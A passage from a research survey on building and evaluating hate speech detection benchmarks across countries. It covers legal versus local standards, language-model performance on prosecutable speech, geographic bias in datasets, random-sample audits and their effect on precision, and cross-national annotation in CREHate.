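| Greece | 0.19 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| Italy | 0.42 | 9 | 16 | 17 | 58 |
| United Kingdom | 0.43 | 8 | 11 | 22 | 59 |

By majority vote, the experts found most of these hateful tweets not prosecutable anywhere. They judged 20 prosecutable under Greek law, 25 under Italian law and 19 under UK law. These totals are similar, but the experts split on 48 of the 100 tweets under Greek law alone. Much of the disagreement was about whether a short text with no context could incite violence. One tweet demanded mass deportation and used the hashtag #BuildThatWall. Two experts saw no clear racial motive, but the third, considering the political climate and the reference to the US–Mexico border, judged it prosecutable.

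Korre and colleagues say that the Italian law overlooks gender, so it excludes many tweets that might be punishable in Greece or the UK. They also found that UK law covered many attacks on immigrants that the Greek and Italian laws did not. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where Italy has the most prosecutable tweets. With three annotators and 100 tweets, the study is better evidence of how much legal readers disagree than of how the three laws differ.

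### One worldwide rule or local standards

A single worldwide rule would give people the same protection wherever they live. A gay man would be protected even if his country's law leaves out sexual orientation or most of his neighbours approve of the abuse. A single rule would also avoid the need to choose between national standards when a post's author, target and readers are in different countries. And it would make test scores easier to compare. If one country's labels follow its criminal law and another's follow public opinion, a gap between the two scores could come from the standards rather than the model.

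A worldwide rule can produce different labels in different countries. A ban on attacking people for their ethnicity covers "Paki" in Britain but not in Pakistan, because the word means different things in the two countries. Supporters of a single rule can therefore accept that annotators need local knowledge and still reject the idea that local opinion should decide what is acceptable.

One argument for local standards is that platforms must obey local law. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to act on illegal content, and what is illegal depends partly on the country. In *Measuring What Matters*, a safety testing guide from Singapore's government technology agency, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) recommend basing definitions of hateful content on the characteristics that national anti-discrimination law protects. They argue that this makes a test more useful in practice, especially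 in regulated sectors.

Another argument is that supposedly universal rules also reflect the places where they were written. Luo and colleagues concede that their definitions may be culturally uniform, since most describe nearly the same behaviour and none comes from the EU. A worldwide list of protected groups could easily leave out the vulnerable workers in the Thai list. People may also reasonably object when a foreign company decides which remarks about their own society are acceptable.

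The most serious objection to local standards is that they can permit abuse. Suppose that most people in a country despise a minority and see insults against it as statements of fact. The country's label for such an insult will be "not hateful", and a model will lose marks for recognising the attack instead of copying the majority. Using law instead of opinion doesn't remove the problem, because legislators can leave the same minority unprotected.

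Local law can also restrict legitimate speech. In *Careful what you say!*, Steinke objects that several political expressions protected by free speech laws only a couple of years earlier have become illegal. A government could go further and define criticism of its officials as hate, and a test based on that law would measure how well a model censors that criticism. The UN definition offers some protection against this because it excludes remarks about states and public officials.

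A compromise is to set a common minimum and let countries add to it. Zufall and colleagues chose the EU's framework decision on hate speech for this reason, calling it a "widely applicable legal minimum standard". But that decision deals with racism and xenophobia, so a minimum based on it would offer little protection to women or gay people.

For most tests, the safest design is to separate what a post means from whether it counts as hate. Local annotators can record whom the post refers to and what it says about them, and the designers can then apply a published rule to those answers. They can store any opinions the annotators give as a separate label, along with whether each annotator belongs to the targeted group. Users can then choose the label they need, such as the legal label for a platform deciding what to report to the police, or the annotators' opinions for a researcher studying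 how a country reacts to a post.

### Models as judges of punishable speech

Luo and colleagues ran an early test of models on legally enforceable definitions of hate speech. Ten law students labelled 488 posts from existing English datasets, with at least three students per post. They found that only 22 posts broke any of the eleven rules, and marked another 28 as unclear. Of 20 posts from a dataset of implicit hate, nine had originally been labelled hateful, but the students judged none of them to be. One of these posts complained about lending money to people who could be deported. The team regarded it as discrimination but not as hate speech in law.

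To get more violations, the team had the students edit harmless posts into hateful ones. It also added plainly harmless posts, for a total of 2,204. GPT-4, the best model, had a macro-F1 of 41.4 across the answers "yes", "no" and "unclear", compared with about 32 for answering "no" every time. GPT-4 also misjudged how serious an offence was when it cited the Canadian ban on advocating genocide for a comment that described women as objects to buy.

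Korre and colleagues tested two models from 2024, Qwen2 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 70 billion. The models rated each tweet from 0 (no expert found it prosecutable) to 3 (all did). The study scored them by mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's rating and the correct one. Without examples or legal text, the errors ranged from 1.26 to 1.84. Adding the text of the law reduced the error in three of six cases and increased it in the other three. A program that always answered 0 would have done much better than either model, with errors of 0.76 for Greece and Italy and 0.68 for the UK.

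Labelled examples helped more than the law did. Qwen2's error for Italy fell to 0.57 when it was given both the law and twelve examples. The best fine-tuned BERT classifiers had errors of 0.54 for Greece, 0.44 for Italy and 0.48 for the UK. With only 100 tweets, small differences between these figures mean little.

German researchers have studied more closely how to put law into a prompt. Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall (2025), in *Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?*, tested prompts for section 130 that ranged from the law's title to its full text and a breakdown into smaller questions. According to the summary in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher, 2026), models did better with the more abstract prompts than with detailed legal information. They barely matched laypeople who followed the annotation scheme and remained well behind legal experts.

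Von Cossel's method, Rulemapping, leaves less of the legal reasoning to the model. A legal researcher first draws the statute as a tree of yes-or-no questions. For section 130(1), the questions in a simplified tree are whether the post incites hatred or calls for violence, whether it targets a protected group, and whether it could disturb the public peace. The model answers each question separately, with short notes on that legal element. An ordinary program then combines the answers with "and" and "or", so the model never directly classifies the post as punishable or not. Writing the tree took about three hours, and refining it on some 50 posts outside the test took another four to five.

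The test used 868 German posts on which two lay annotators agreed. Von Cossel compared the tree with two prompts. The long prompt contained the same legal material and instructions to reason step by step, while the short one only named the offence.

| Model | Tree: precision | Tree: recall | Long prompt: precision | Long prompt: recall | Short prompt: precision | Short prompt: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
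| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| o1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.97 |

With either prompt, the models caught nearly all punishable posts in most cases, but more than half of their flags were wrong. Von Cossel attributes these errors to confusion between offensive and illegal content. Most of the prompted models flagged Holocaust denial, for example, which a different subsection bans. The long prompt did little to correct these errors, so the gain from the tree seems to come from its structure rather than the extra legal information.

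The tree worked well for only three of the six models. DeepSeek V3 still flagged too many posts, and GPT-5 mini missed 86% of punishable posts. A strict tree makes such misses likely, because one wrong "no" on a required element makes the final answer "no".

Results were weaker on 102 posts that a legal expert had labelled. GPT-4o with the tree caught eight of the nine punishable posts and raised five false alarms, compared with 22 for the long prompt. Nine posts are too few for a reliable estimate of recall. The main test may have been too easy, because it left out the 132 posts on which the lay annotators disagreed. Von Cossel is affiliated with the company behind Rulemapping, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

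Gnadt and colleagues worked on a related problem for GermEval 2026, a competition for German language processing. They had to find posts that break the laws on insult and defamation. These laws protect a person's honour, so a post can break them without attacking anyone for their group identity. The labelled data had 3,263 tweets, about 13% of them criminally relevant. The team tested four open models, varying how much legal information the models received and whether they were given labelled examples.

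The best setup in the main experiments used Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters and had a macro-F1 of 0.733. It caught 74% of the relevant tweets, but only 44.5% of its flags were correct. The four models' best setups missed between 26% and 57% of the relevant tweets. A simple program that copied the label of the most similarly worded training tweet scored 0.644, higher than the best setups of two of the models. This suggests that the tweets share much of their vocabulary, so the scores may not carry over to other data.

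Detailed legal information helped here, contrary to Ludwig and colleagues' finding. Average macro-F1 rose from 0.534 when the prompt gave only the sections' numbers and titles to 0.592 when the model answered six legal questions one by one. GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.440 to 0.716, although the second setup also included labelled examples. The two studies used different offences, models and examples, so it remains unclear when detail helps.

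Fine-tuning was again competitive. A small Gemma 4 model, E4B, reached 0.741 after training on the labelled tweets. Its flags were correct more often, at 70%, but it missed 57% of the relevant tweets. Gnadt and colleagues recommend using the prompted models to sort posts before human review, not to remove them automatically.

Some legal questions cannot be answered from the text of a post alone. For example, whether a damaging factual claim is defamatory can depend on whether it is true, which a court would have to establish from evidence. When Gnadt and colleagues labelled the individual legal steps, they resolved undecided cases as "not punishable". That label can therefore mean that the post is lawful or only that the text is not enough to decide.

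### Platform rules and the people they protect

A platform's rule on slurs can differ from the opinion of the group it protects when the slur is reclaimed, meaning that members of the group use it among themselves with pride or affection. Chance and Chang tested eight language models on 300 posts containing slurs for Black people, gay people or women. At least five annotators from the relevant community had judged whether the slur in each post was reclaimed. They were told to assume that the author belonged to the group.

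The models agreed poorly with the community majority, with Cohen's kappa between −0.10 and 0.30. Agreement was lowest for the slur against Black people, where nearly every model did worse than chance. About 59% of the posts used a slur in a reclaimed way, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only when the prompt included definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use.

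Part of the disagreement comes from the test design. Some moderation models cannot answer a question about reclamation, so Chance and Chang counted any warning of harm as "derogatory". One of these models, WildGuard, which was built to screen conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed post.

Changing the rule helped in some cases. Google's ShieldGemma applies a policy given in the prompt, and the original policy explicitly prohibits racial slurs. When Chance and Chang added that reclaimed language is not a violation, the model's F1 for reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The model's estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the new wording could let more real abuse through.

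## Choosing posts that represent a country's speech

After choosing a standard, test designers need posts to apply it to. A test for Kenya should contain what Kenyans post, in roughly the same proportions. Few existing datasets come close, because many of their creators searched for posts that were likely to be hateful, and most creators of English datasets did not record which countries the posts came from.

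### Countries in existing datasets

For *From Languages to Geographies*, Tonneau and colleagues looked for hate speech datasets in Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. They found 143 candidates through a catalogue, an earlier survey and Google searches, and kept the 75 that were documented, obtainable and about hate speech in the UN's broad sense. English's share fell from all of the datasets in 2016 to 39% in 2023, but it still had 29 datasets, compared with 12 for Arabic and three for Indonesian. The team could not obtain half of the Indonesian datasets it had identified.

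Counting datasets by language does not show which countries the posts came from, so the team looked up locations for English, Arabic and Spanish tweets. It collected the tweets' identification numbers from 19 datasets and used them to request location data from Twitter. If a tweet had a geotag (coordinates attached by the user's device), the team assigned its author to the country containing those coordinates. Otherwise, it used Google's geocoding service to convert the location in the author's profile to a country. In a manual check, 92 to 96% of these conversions were correct.

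This method assigned a country to 52% of the posts in the Arabic datasets, 27% in the Spanish ones and 8% in the English ones. Some datasets had no identification numbers, some tweets were no longer available, and some users had given no location or a joke such as "Planet Earth". Users in some countries may also be more willing to state where they live. The English results therefore show roughly which countries dominate, but they don't give reliable shares for each.

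Tonneau and colleagues compared the authors' countries with two larger groups: everyone who speaks the language, and its speakers on Facebook and Instagram.

| Language | Overrepresented countries | Underrepresented countries |
|---|---|---|
| English | United States, United Kingdom, Australia, Canada | India, Nigeria, Pakistan |
| Arabic | Jordan and, to a lesser extent, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait | Egypt, Algeria, Iraq |
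| Spanish | Chile, Spain | Colombia, Venezuela, Peru |

Among users whose country was known, most who posted in English were from the United States or United Kingdom, most who posted in Arabic were from Jordan, and most who posted in Spanish were from Chile or Spain. For Arabic and Spanish, the imbalance comes largely from deliberate choices. The largest Arabic dataset was collected by looking for users in Jordan, and one Spanish dataset by searching for Chilean expressions. These choices are sensible for a detector meant for one country, but they cause problems when someone pools the datasets and treats the result as representative of Arabic or Spanish in general.

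The English datasets mostly reflect Twitter's user base. The correlation between each country's share of the people who wrote the posts and its share of English-speaking Twitter users was 0.99. Some large gaps between these shares remained, which is possible even with such a high correlation when one country dominates both groups. Creators of English datasets almost never mentioned a focus on any country, so they probably did not intend the imbalance between countries.

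This kind of imbalance can cause both false alarms and missed hate speech. The Spanish verb "fregar" can have a misogynistic undertone in Spain but not in Ecuador, so a detector trained on posts from Spain might flag harmless Ecuadorean ones. The Fulani, an ethnic group, are a common target of online hate in Nigeria but not in the United States or Britain, so American and British posts give a detector few examples of the insults aimed at them.

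The annotators' origins matter too. About two-thirds of the Spanish and Arabic datasets included the origins of both posts and annotators, and the two matched at least partly. None of the English datasets included both. In one English dataset, 48% of the crowdworkers who labelled the tweets were from Venezuela. Tonneau and colleagues recommend tying each new dataset to a language and a place, recruiting annotators from that place and publishing both facts.

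### Keyword searches

Searching for slurs and threats is an easy way to collect hateful posts, but even very explicit phrases are often used for other purposes. For their 2026 Twitter audit, Tonneau and colleagues searched a full day of tweets for nine phrases, in four languages, that openly call for killing Jews, Muslims or Black people. They read the 90 matches and found that only five were genuine violent hate.

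Keyword searches miss hateful posts that contain none of the chosen words. Designers who don't know a local insult won't search for it, so their test will contain few posts that use it. The detector's score may look good because the hardest posts are missing. The harmless posts in such a collection are also unusual, since they share vocabulary with hateful ones. Keyword searches are still useful for gathering training examples, but a detector's score on the posts they find does not show how it would perform on everything people in a country post.

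### A random sample from one day

*HATEDAY* samples tweets at random instead of selecting them by keyword. Tonneau and colleagues started from all tweets posted in the 24 hours from September 21, 2022, and removed retweets. They then drew 20,000 tweets in each of the eight languages covered in their earlier survey. They drew another 20,000 each for India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States, where people tweet mainly in English, bringing the total to 240,000. They assigned users to countries by profile location.

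Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority label was final. They first practised on batches of 100 posts until their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) reached 0.7. In the main task, all three agreed on 93.4% of tweets, although high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every tweet is harmless.

The annotators of the country samples were local, except for one German living in the United States. Annotators were less closely matched to the language samples. For example, all three annotators of the Spanish tweets came from Mexico, although the tweets could come from any Spanish-speaking country. A Mexican reader may miss an insult from Chile, so the Spanish results tell us less about any one country than the Kenyan or Indian results do.

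On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful. The rate was 1.7% in India, 0.5% in the United States, 0.3% in Nigeria and 0.2% in Kenya. The paper also gives a count of 430 hateful Indian tweets, which would be about 2.2% of the sample, so one of the two Indian figures must be wrong. India has the highest rate by either figure.

The targets of hate also differed:

- In India, 41% of hateful tweets attacked people for their religion, and most of these attacked Muslims. India was also the only place where the annotators found hate based on caste.
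- In the United States, attacks on political groups were common.
- In Nigeria, political hate was less common.
- In Kenya, the annotators found no religious hate at all, but they had only 31 hateful tweets, so it could easily have been missing by chance.

A test that used the American mix of hate speech targets for every country would include too little religious hate in its Indian posts and too much political hate in its Nigerian posts.

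### Detection scores on random tweets

Tonneau and colleagues ran detectors on the random tweets, on academic datasets and on HateCheck, a set of functional tests covering six of the eight languages. Average precision was 9.4% on the random tweets, 40% on the academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck. These figures are averages over all detectors, languages and countries.

The table shows the scores of Llama 3.1, a prompted language model with 8 billion parameters, and the score of the best detector on the random tweets.

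| Sample | Llama 3.1, academic datasets | Llama 3.1, functional tests | Llama 3.1, random tweets | Best detector, random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 10.0 | 76.4 | 1.2 | 10.2 |
| English | 38.8 | 88.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| French | 33.5 | 84.9 | 7.3 | 37.7 |
| German | 18.9 | 84.2 | 5.8 | 19.3 |
| Indonesian | 62.8 | – | 2.5 | 11.1 |
| Portuguese | 15.5 | 84.8 | 2.2 | 14.5 |
| Spanish | 39.4 | 84.9 | 7.2 | 34.1 |
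| Turkish | 39.3 | – | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| India | 50.9 | – | 13.4 | 42.9 |
| Kenya | 24.3 | – | 1.5 | 9.1 |
| Nigeria | 32.0 | – | 2.6 | 30.9 |
| United States | 38.8 | – | 4.9 | 12.3 |

Good scores on the other tests did not predict good scores on random tweets. Llama 3.1 did better on Indonesian than on any other language in the academic datasets, but reached only 2.5% on random Indonesian tweets. Perspective was the best detector in ten of the twelve samples of random tweets, while publicly available classifiers did better on the German and Nigerian ones. The best detectors averaged 23.1% for the five European languages and 9.3% for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish.

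Even these detectors made too many mistakes to remove posts automatically. No threshold in any sample gave both precision and recall above 50%, and the highest F1 was 47%, for India.

The fall in average precision from 87.2% to 9.4% overstates how much harder random tweets are to classify. A random ranking has an average precision equal to the share of posts that are hateful, so a test with more hateful posts starts from a higher base. Hateful posts are far more common in academic datasets than on Twitter, so a detector that separated hateful from harmless posts equally well in both would still score lower on the random tweets. One English classifier reached 65.9% on the functional tests but only 0.6% on random English tweets, barely better than chance, since 0.4% of those tweets were hateful.

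Comparisons between countries have the same problem. The best score for India is about 25 times the prevalence of hate there, while the best score for Kenya is almost 60 times. The gap between 42.9% for India and 9.1% for Kenya is therefore weak evidence that Perspective handles Indian posts better.

### The effect of prevalence on precision

The effect on precision at a fixed threshold is easier to calculate. Let π be the prevalence, R the recall and f the false positive rate, meaning the share of harmless posts that the detector flags. Then

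precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)f).

Suppose that a detector has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, and that it classifies 100,000 posts.

| | Half of posts hateful | 1.7% hateful, as in India | 0.2% hateful, as in Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 50,000 | 1,700 | 200 |
| Hateful posts flagged | 40,000 | 1,360 | 160 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 2,500 | 4,915 | 4,990 |
| Precision | 94% | 22% | 3% |

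The detector distinguishes hateful posts from harmless ones equally well in all three cases. It wrongly flags about as many posts at the Indian rate as at the Kenyan rate, but at the Kenyan rate there are far fewer hateful posts to find. A platform that saw 94% precision on a balanced test might decide to remove flagged posts automatically, but in Kenya about 97 of every 100 posts it removed would be harmless.

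For at least half of its flags to be correct, the detector would need a false positive rate of at most 1.4% at the Indian prevalence and 0.16% at the Kenyan one. Getting from 5% to 0.16% would mean cutting the false positive rate by a factor of about 30 without losing recall.

A balanced test can still be useful if its designers report recall and the false positive rate. Anyone who knows the prevalence of hate speech on a platform can then work out the precision to expect there. This works only if the hateful and harmless posts in the test each resemble those on the platform. A false positive rate measured on posts from a keyword search could be much too high, because many of the harmless posts contain slurs. The rate could be too low if the designers added obviously innocent posts to balance the data.

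The detector in the example is probably better than many real ones. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) reports how Sonnet, one of Anthropic's Claude models, rated 60,668 comments on news articles. The task appears to have been finding toxic comments, a broader category than hate speech. Human annotators marked about 7.5% of the comments. Sonnet found 74.5% of these but also flagged 23.2% of the others, so its precision was about 21%. With the same error rates and a prevalence of 0.2%, precision would be about 0.6%.

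With a stricter threshold, set to flag 7.5% of comments, Sonnet had a false positive rate of 5.0%, the same as in the example. But its recall was only 38.2%, less than half of the 80% assumed there. Error rates for toxicity may differ from those for hate speech, but the results show how much recall a model can lose when its user tries to reduce false alarms.

### Offensive posts and neglected targets

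Hateful posts are rare, so false alarms can make up a large share of the posts a detector flags. Offensive posts cause many of these errors. Tonneau and colleagues found that, on average, 32.3% of the 50 tweets with the highest hate scores in each sample were offensive but not hateful. In the Arabic, English, Portuguese, American and Kenyan samples, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones at the top of the ranking. Offensive tweets contain many of the same swear words as hateful ones, so a detector that relies on vocabulary gives them high scores.

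The ratio of offensive to hateful posts therefore also affects precision. French had 2.5 offensive tweets for each hateful one, and Portuguese had 19. Suppose a detector flags 80% of hateful tweets, 20% of offensive ones and no neutral ones. For every 100 hateful tweets in French, it would flag 80 of them and 50 offensive ones, a precision of 62%. In Portuguese, it would flag 80 hateful tweets and 380 offensive ones, a precision of 17%. A test that leaves out offensive posts, or includes them in the wrong proportion, would not show this difference.

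Some neutral tweets also received high scores. Several quoted hate speech to discuss it, such as one asking whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". Others were only a few letters away from being hateful. Many were replies that might have been hateful, but the annotators could not tell without seeing the original post. One referred to "illegal migrants" and added that "they say it themselves". Showing annotators the whole conversation might change the labels of such replies.

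The team also examined hateful tweets that the best detector ranked below the top 1%. Political hate was overrepresented among these misses in ten of the twelve samples, and gender-based hate in seven. Religious and racial hate was usually underrepresented. The detectors also tended to miss tweets on which annotators disagreed.

Tonneau and colleagues suspected that academic datasets concentrate on the wrong targets. For each language or country, they listed the share of datasets covering each type of target and the share of hateful tweets aimed at it. They compared the two lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the proportions are identical and 0 when the lists have no target in common. The best detector's average precision tended to be higher where the lists matched more closely, with a correlation of 0.76 (p = 0.003). The amount of labelled data did not correlate significantly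 with performance (r = −0.47, p = 0.127).

The best detector scored 10.1% on English tweets and 37.7% on French ones, even though the pooled English datasets have 590,142 labelled posts and the French datasets only 18,071. Political hate is common in English tweets but rare in English datasets. A new dataset may benefit more from covering the groups that people in a country attack than from adding thousands of posts about targets that other datasets already cover.

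The correlation does not prove that matching the targets improves detection. It rests on only twelve samples, and the English and American ones overlap. India had well-matched targets but also the highest prevalence of hate, and high prevalence by itself raises average precision. Perspective was the best detector in most samples, and the posts Jigsaw trained it on may differ from those in academic datasets. Labels can still be useful despite the weak correlation with the amount of data, since fine-tuning on posts in the target language helped greatly in the experiments by Bokaei and colleagues.

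Detectors miss some political hate because *HATEDAY* defines hate speech broadly enough to include attacks on political groups. If a detector was built to find attacks on race or religion, leaving those posts unflagged would be correct under its own definition.

### Later tests on random samples

The 2026 audit by Tonneau and colleagues addresses two limitations of *HATEDAY*, its definition of hate speech and its small prompted models. The team drew 30,000 random tweets from the same day for each of the same languages and countries, and applied Twitter's policy, which does not protect political groups. The table compares the results for the four countries.

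| Country | Hateful tweets, *HATEDAY* | Hateful tweets, 2026 audit | Best average precision, *HATEDAY* | Best average precision, 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.7% | 0.56% | 42.9% | 28% |
| United States | 0.5% | 0.17% | 12.3% | 7% |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 0.17% | 30.9% | 5% |
| Kenya | 0.2% | 0.20% | 9.1% | 10% |

The definition of hate changes how countries compare. In *HATEDAY*, hate was more than twice as common in American tweets as in Kenyan ones. In the audit it was about equally common, with 52 hateful tweets in the American sample and 59 in the Kenyan one. Political hate probably accounts for much of the difference between the two results.

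Removing political targets did not raise average precision in India or the United States, even though detectors had often missed political hate. The lower prevalence of hate lowers the scores and may hide an improvement. The best American score was about 25 times the prevalence in *HATEDAY* and about 40 times in the audit. But the maximum possible ratio is higher when hate is rarer, so the increase does not show whether detection improved.

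Nigeria's result changed most. In *HATEDAY*, a classifier trained on Nigerian tweets reached 30.9%, far ahead of Perspective's 8.6%. In the audit, which included the same classifier, Perspective came first with only 5%. Tonneau and colleagues had already suggested that the classifier may have led in *HATEDAY* because the annotation guidelines drew on the definition and instructions used for the classifier's training data. Its advantage may have come from training on labels that followed similar rules, as well as from training on Nigerian speech.

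GPT-5.1 is much more capable than the prompted models in *HATEDAY*, but its low precision in the audit suggests that a better model alone does not solve the problem. But the team used only one prompt, and stronger models have appeared since. The fine-tuned classifiers and Perspective were more useful for ranking. The 3.2% of tweets that the best detector scored highest contained about half of all hateful tweets, so a platform could send those posts to human reviewers first, though reviewing them would take considerable labour.

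Annotators agreed more on the four country samples (Fleiss' kappa between 0.50 and 0.64) than on English tweets from anywhere in the world (0.42). The annotators of the country samples may have found the posts easier to judge because they knew the local references. Differences between the teams of annotators could also explain the gap.

Researchers have also begun to use random posts from Bluesky, a platform similar to Twitter. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) tested the platform's own moderation system on two samples of 1,000 posts. One contained posts that the system had labelled as harmful, and human annotators agreed with 83.7% of these labels. The other was a random sample of posts from 2025, and the system found only 22.2% of the harmful ones. Looking only at the labelled posts would have made the system seem to work well.

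The two-sample design is practical because a random sample alone may contain too few flagged posts to measure precision. But the labelled sample was drawn to cover nine kinds of harm, including pornography and self-harm. Unless the researchers weighted each kind by how common it is, 83.7% is not the precision across all of the system's labels. The study also combines all harms and does not compare countries, so it does not measure how well Bluesky detects hate speech in any one country.

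A test can use recent posts and still be unrepresentative. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) used Bluesky posts from August 2025 but kept only those written entirely in English. It also excluded replies and posts with links or mentions of other users. Excluding replies from the Twitter audit would have removed 57% of the Indian and American tweets and 72% of the Nigerian ones.

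### Speech that a random sample misses

A random sample represents only the collection it was drawn from. Both Twitter studies used a single day in 2022. A day just after a terrorist attack or before an election would probably have more hate and different targets. A single day may also provide too few hateful tweets for smaller countries. The *HATEDAY* figures imply that users whom the team could place in Kenya posted about 193,000 tweets a day. At the rate of hate the team found, labelling all of them would have produced only about 300 hateful tweets.

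The country samples also leave out most users. According to Tonneau and colleagues, only about 25% of users in the full dataset had a profile location that the team could match to a country. These users may differ from the rest, for instance if people who post hate prefer to hide where they live. Emigrants may also name the country they came from, so a tweet assigned to Nigeria could have been posted in London.

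Twitter users are not typical of a country's population, and posts on other platforms may attack different groups. The samples were meant for comparing English across countries, so they give little information about hate in the other languages people write in, such as Hindi and Tamil in India or Swahili in Kenya. They also do not cover hate in images, audio and video. Designers should therefore sample posts from the platform where they plan to use the detector, and in the languages it will need to handle.

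Test designers also have to decide whether the test should represent what people write or what people see. In the audit, 66.9% of hateful tweets received no likes, replies or shares in the first ten minutes, while 11% received 80% of the engagement with hateful tweets in that time. The team therefore drew a second sample of 15,000 tweets for each language and country, giving tweets with more engagement a greater chance of selection. This sample is better for estimating how much hate readers encounter, but it excludes tweets with no early engagement, so it cannot be used to estimate how much hate people post.

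If random sampling finds too few hateful posts, designers can use a detector to find more and still get a representative result. They could label all of the highest-scoring posts and a random sample of the rest, then weight each post by the inverse of its chance of selection. If they labelled one in fifty posts from a group, each labelled post would count fifty times. About half of hateful tweets had scores in the top 3.2%, so this could save much of the labelling. But each hateful post found among the low-scoring ones would have a large effect on the estimates, so designers would still need to label many harmless posts to measure how much the detector misses.

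## Labelling the same posts in several countries

A random sample of Kenyan tweets can be used to measure how well a detector works on Kenyan speech. To find out whether Kenyans and Americans would judge the same tweet differently, researchers need people in both countries to label the same posts. Lee and colleagues took this approach with CREHate, a set of 1,580 English posts, each with a separate label from each of Australia, the United Kingdom, Singapore, the United States and South Africa.

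### Building CREHate

The team took 980 posts from SBIC, an older collection of toxic posts that mainly reflects North America. To add local material, they surveyed people in the other four countries about which groups are often attacked there and what hateful words people use for them. Respondents had to be nationals who lived in the country and had spent most of their lives there. The team continued the survey until they had at least 20 keywords for each country.

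The team then used the groups and keywords to search Reddit and the YouTube channels of news organisations, and drew 300 comments for each country. Two local annotators gave every comment a preliminary label. From each country, the team kept 50 comments that neither annotator called hateful, 50 that one did and 50 that both did. Two people from the same country had therefore already disagreed about a third of the local posts. CREHate has many more borderline posts than a random sample would, so its rates of disagreement don't apply to online posts in general.

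Five people from each country then judged every post to produce the country labels, using a definition of hate speech based on the UN's. This was an unusual form of descriptive annotation, because the guidelines asked annotators to label posts "based on your cultural perspectives" and to think about how people of their nationality would see them. The labels therefore mix personal opinions with guesses about what compatriots think.

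### Agreement between countries

All five countries gave the same label to 56.2% of the posts. Another 25.5% split four to one, and the remaining 18.3% split three to two. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% of posts on average. Agreement was highest between Australia and the UK, at 83.7%, and lowest between Singapore and South Africa, at 74.0%.

Much of the agreement among the five countries was on posts that none of them found hateful. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025), which reuses the dataset, reports that all five labelled 365 posts as hateful. That implies 523 posts that no country labelled as hateful and 1,057 that at least one did. All five agreed on only about 35% of the posts that any of them labelled as hateful.

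People from the country where a post was written sometimes judge it less strictly than people elsewhere. One Singaporean comment calls the attitude of Malays "holier than thou" and "kinda sickening". Most Australian and British annotators labelled it as hateful, but most Singaporean annotators did not. Outsiders can also be less strict. A racist joke about trees in Harlem was labelled as hateful by the majority in every country except South Africa. South Africans may not have known that Harlem is a historically Black part of New York.

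Average agreement between pairs of countries was 76.2% on the locally collected posts and 80.5% on the SBIC posts. A test built only from American posts would therefore make countries look more alike than they are.

### Country differences and individual differences

Panels of five are small enough to disagree by chance. To check for this, Lee and colleagues ignored nationality and drew two random groups of five labels from the 25 available for each post. They took the majority vote in each group, compared the results and repeated the process 100,000 times. The mixed groups agreed on 81% of posts on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

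Australia and the UK agreed more often than mixed groups did, by about three standard deviations. Singapore and South Africa's 74.0% agreement is more than eight standard deviations below the mixed-group average. Chance differences between individuals cannot explain a gap that large, so nationality clearly affects how people label the posts.

The same check shows that much of the disagreement between countries has causes other than nationality. Groups of mixed nationality disagreed with each other on about 19% of posts, and groups from different countries on about 21%. For an average pair of countries, nationality adds only about two percentage points to the disagreement that small panels produce anyway. For Singapore and South Africa, it adds about seven.

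A simple calculation shows how unreliable a panel of five can be. Suppose that 60% of a country's people would call a post hateful. If five of them are chosen at random, the chance that at least three call it hateful is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

Suppose 60% of people in a country would call a post hateful. The majority label from a panel of five annotators would then be wrong about a third of the time, and two separate panels from that country would disagree 43% of the time. If 80% of people would call the post hateful, the panel would get it right 94% of the time. Five annotators are therefore enough for clear cases but not for contested ones, and even 25 would get the 60% case right only about 85% of the time. Designers could measure this disagreement by recruiting two panels in each country and comparing their labels.

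Larger studies also find both country effects and wide individual variation. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive 4,554 English comments were. It grouped the countries into eight regions, and at least three people from each region rated every comment. In most regions, people agreed with one another more than with people from other regions. But agreement was very low within every region, with reliability scores of 0.09 to 0.14, partly because the team deliberately chose many comments on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

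Annotators from different regions disagreed most about comments that mention a religion, gender or sexual orientation, more than about comments chosen because they had caused disagreement before. Hate speech tests consist largely of posts about such groups, so the choice of annotators matters especially for these tests.

The 2018 study *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual* based the conclusion in its title on 18,125 toxicity ratings by crowdworkers in 50 countries. Both this study and *D3CODE* measured broader categories than hate speech, so the relative size of country and individual differences could be different for hate speech.

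### Reasons for disagreement

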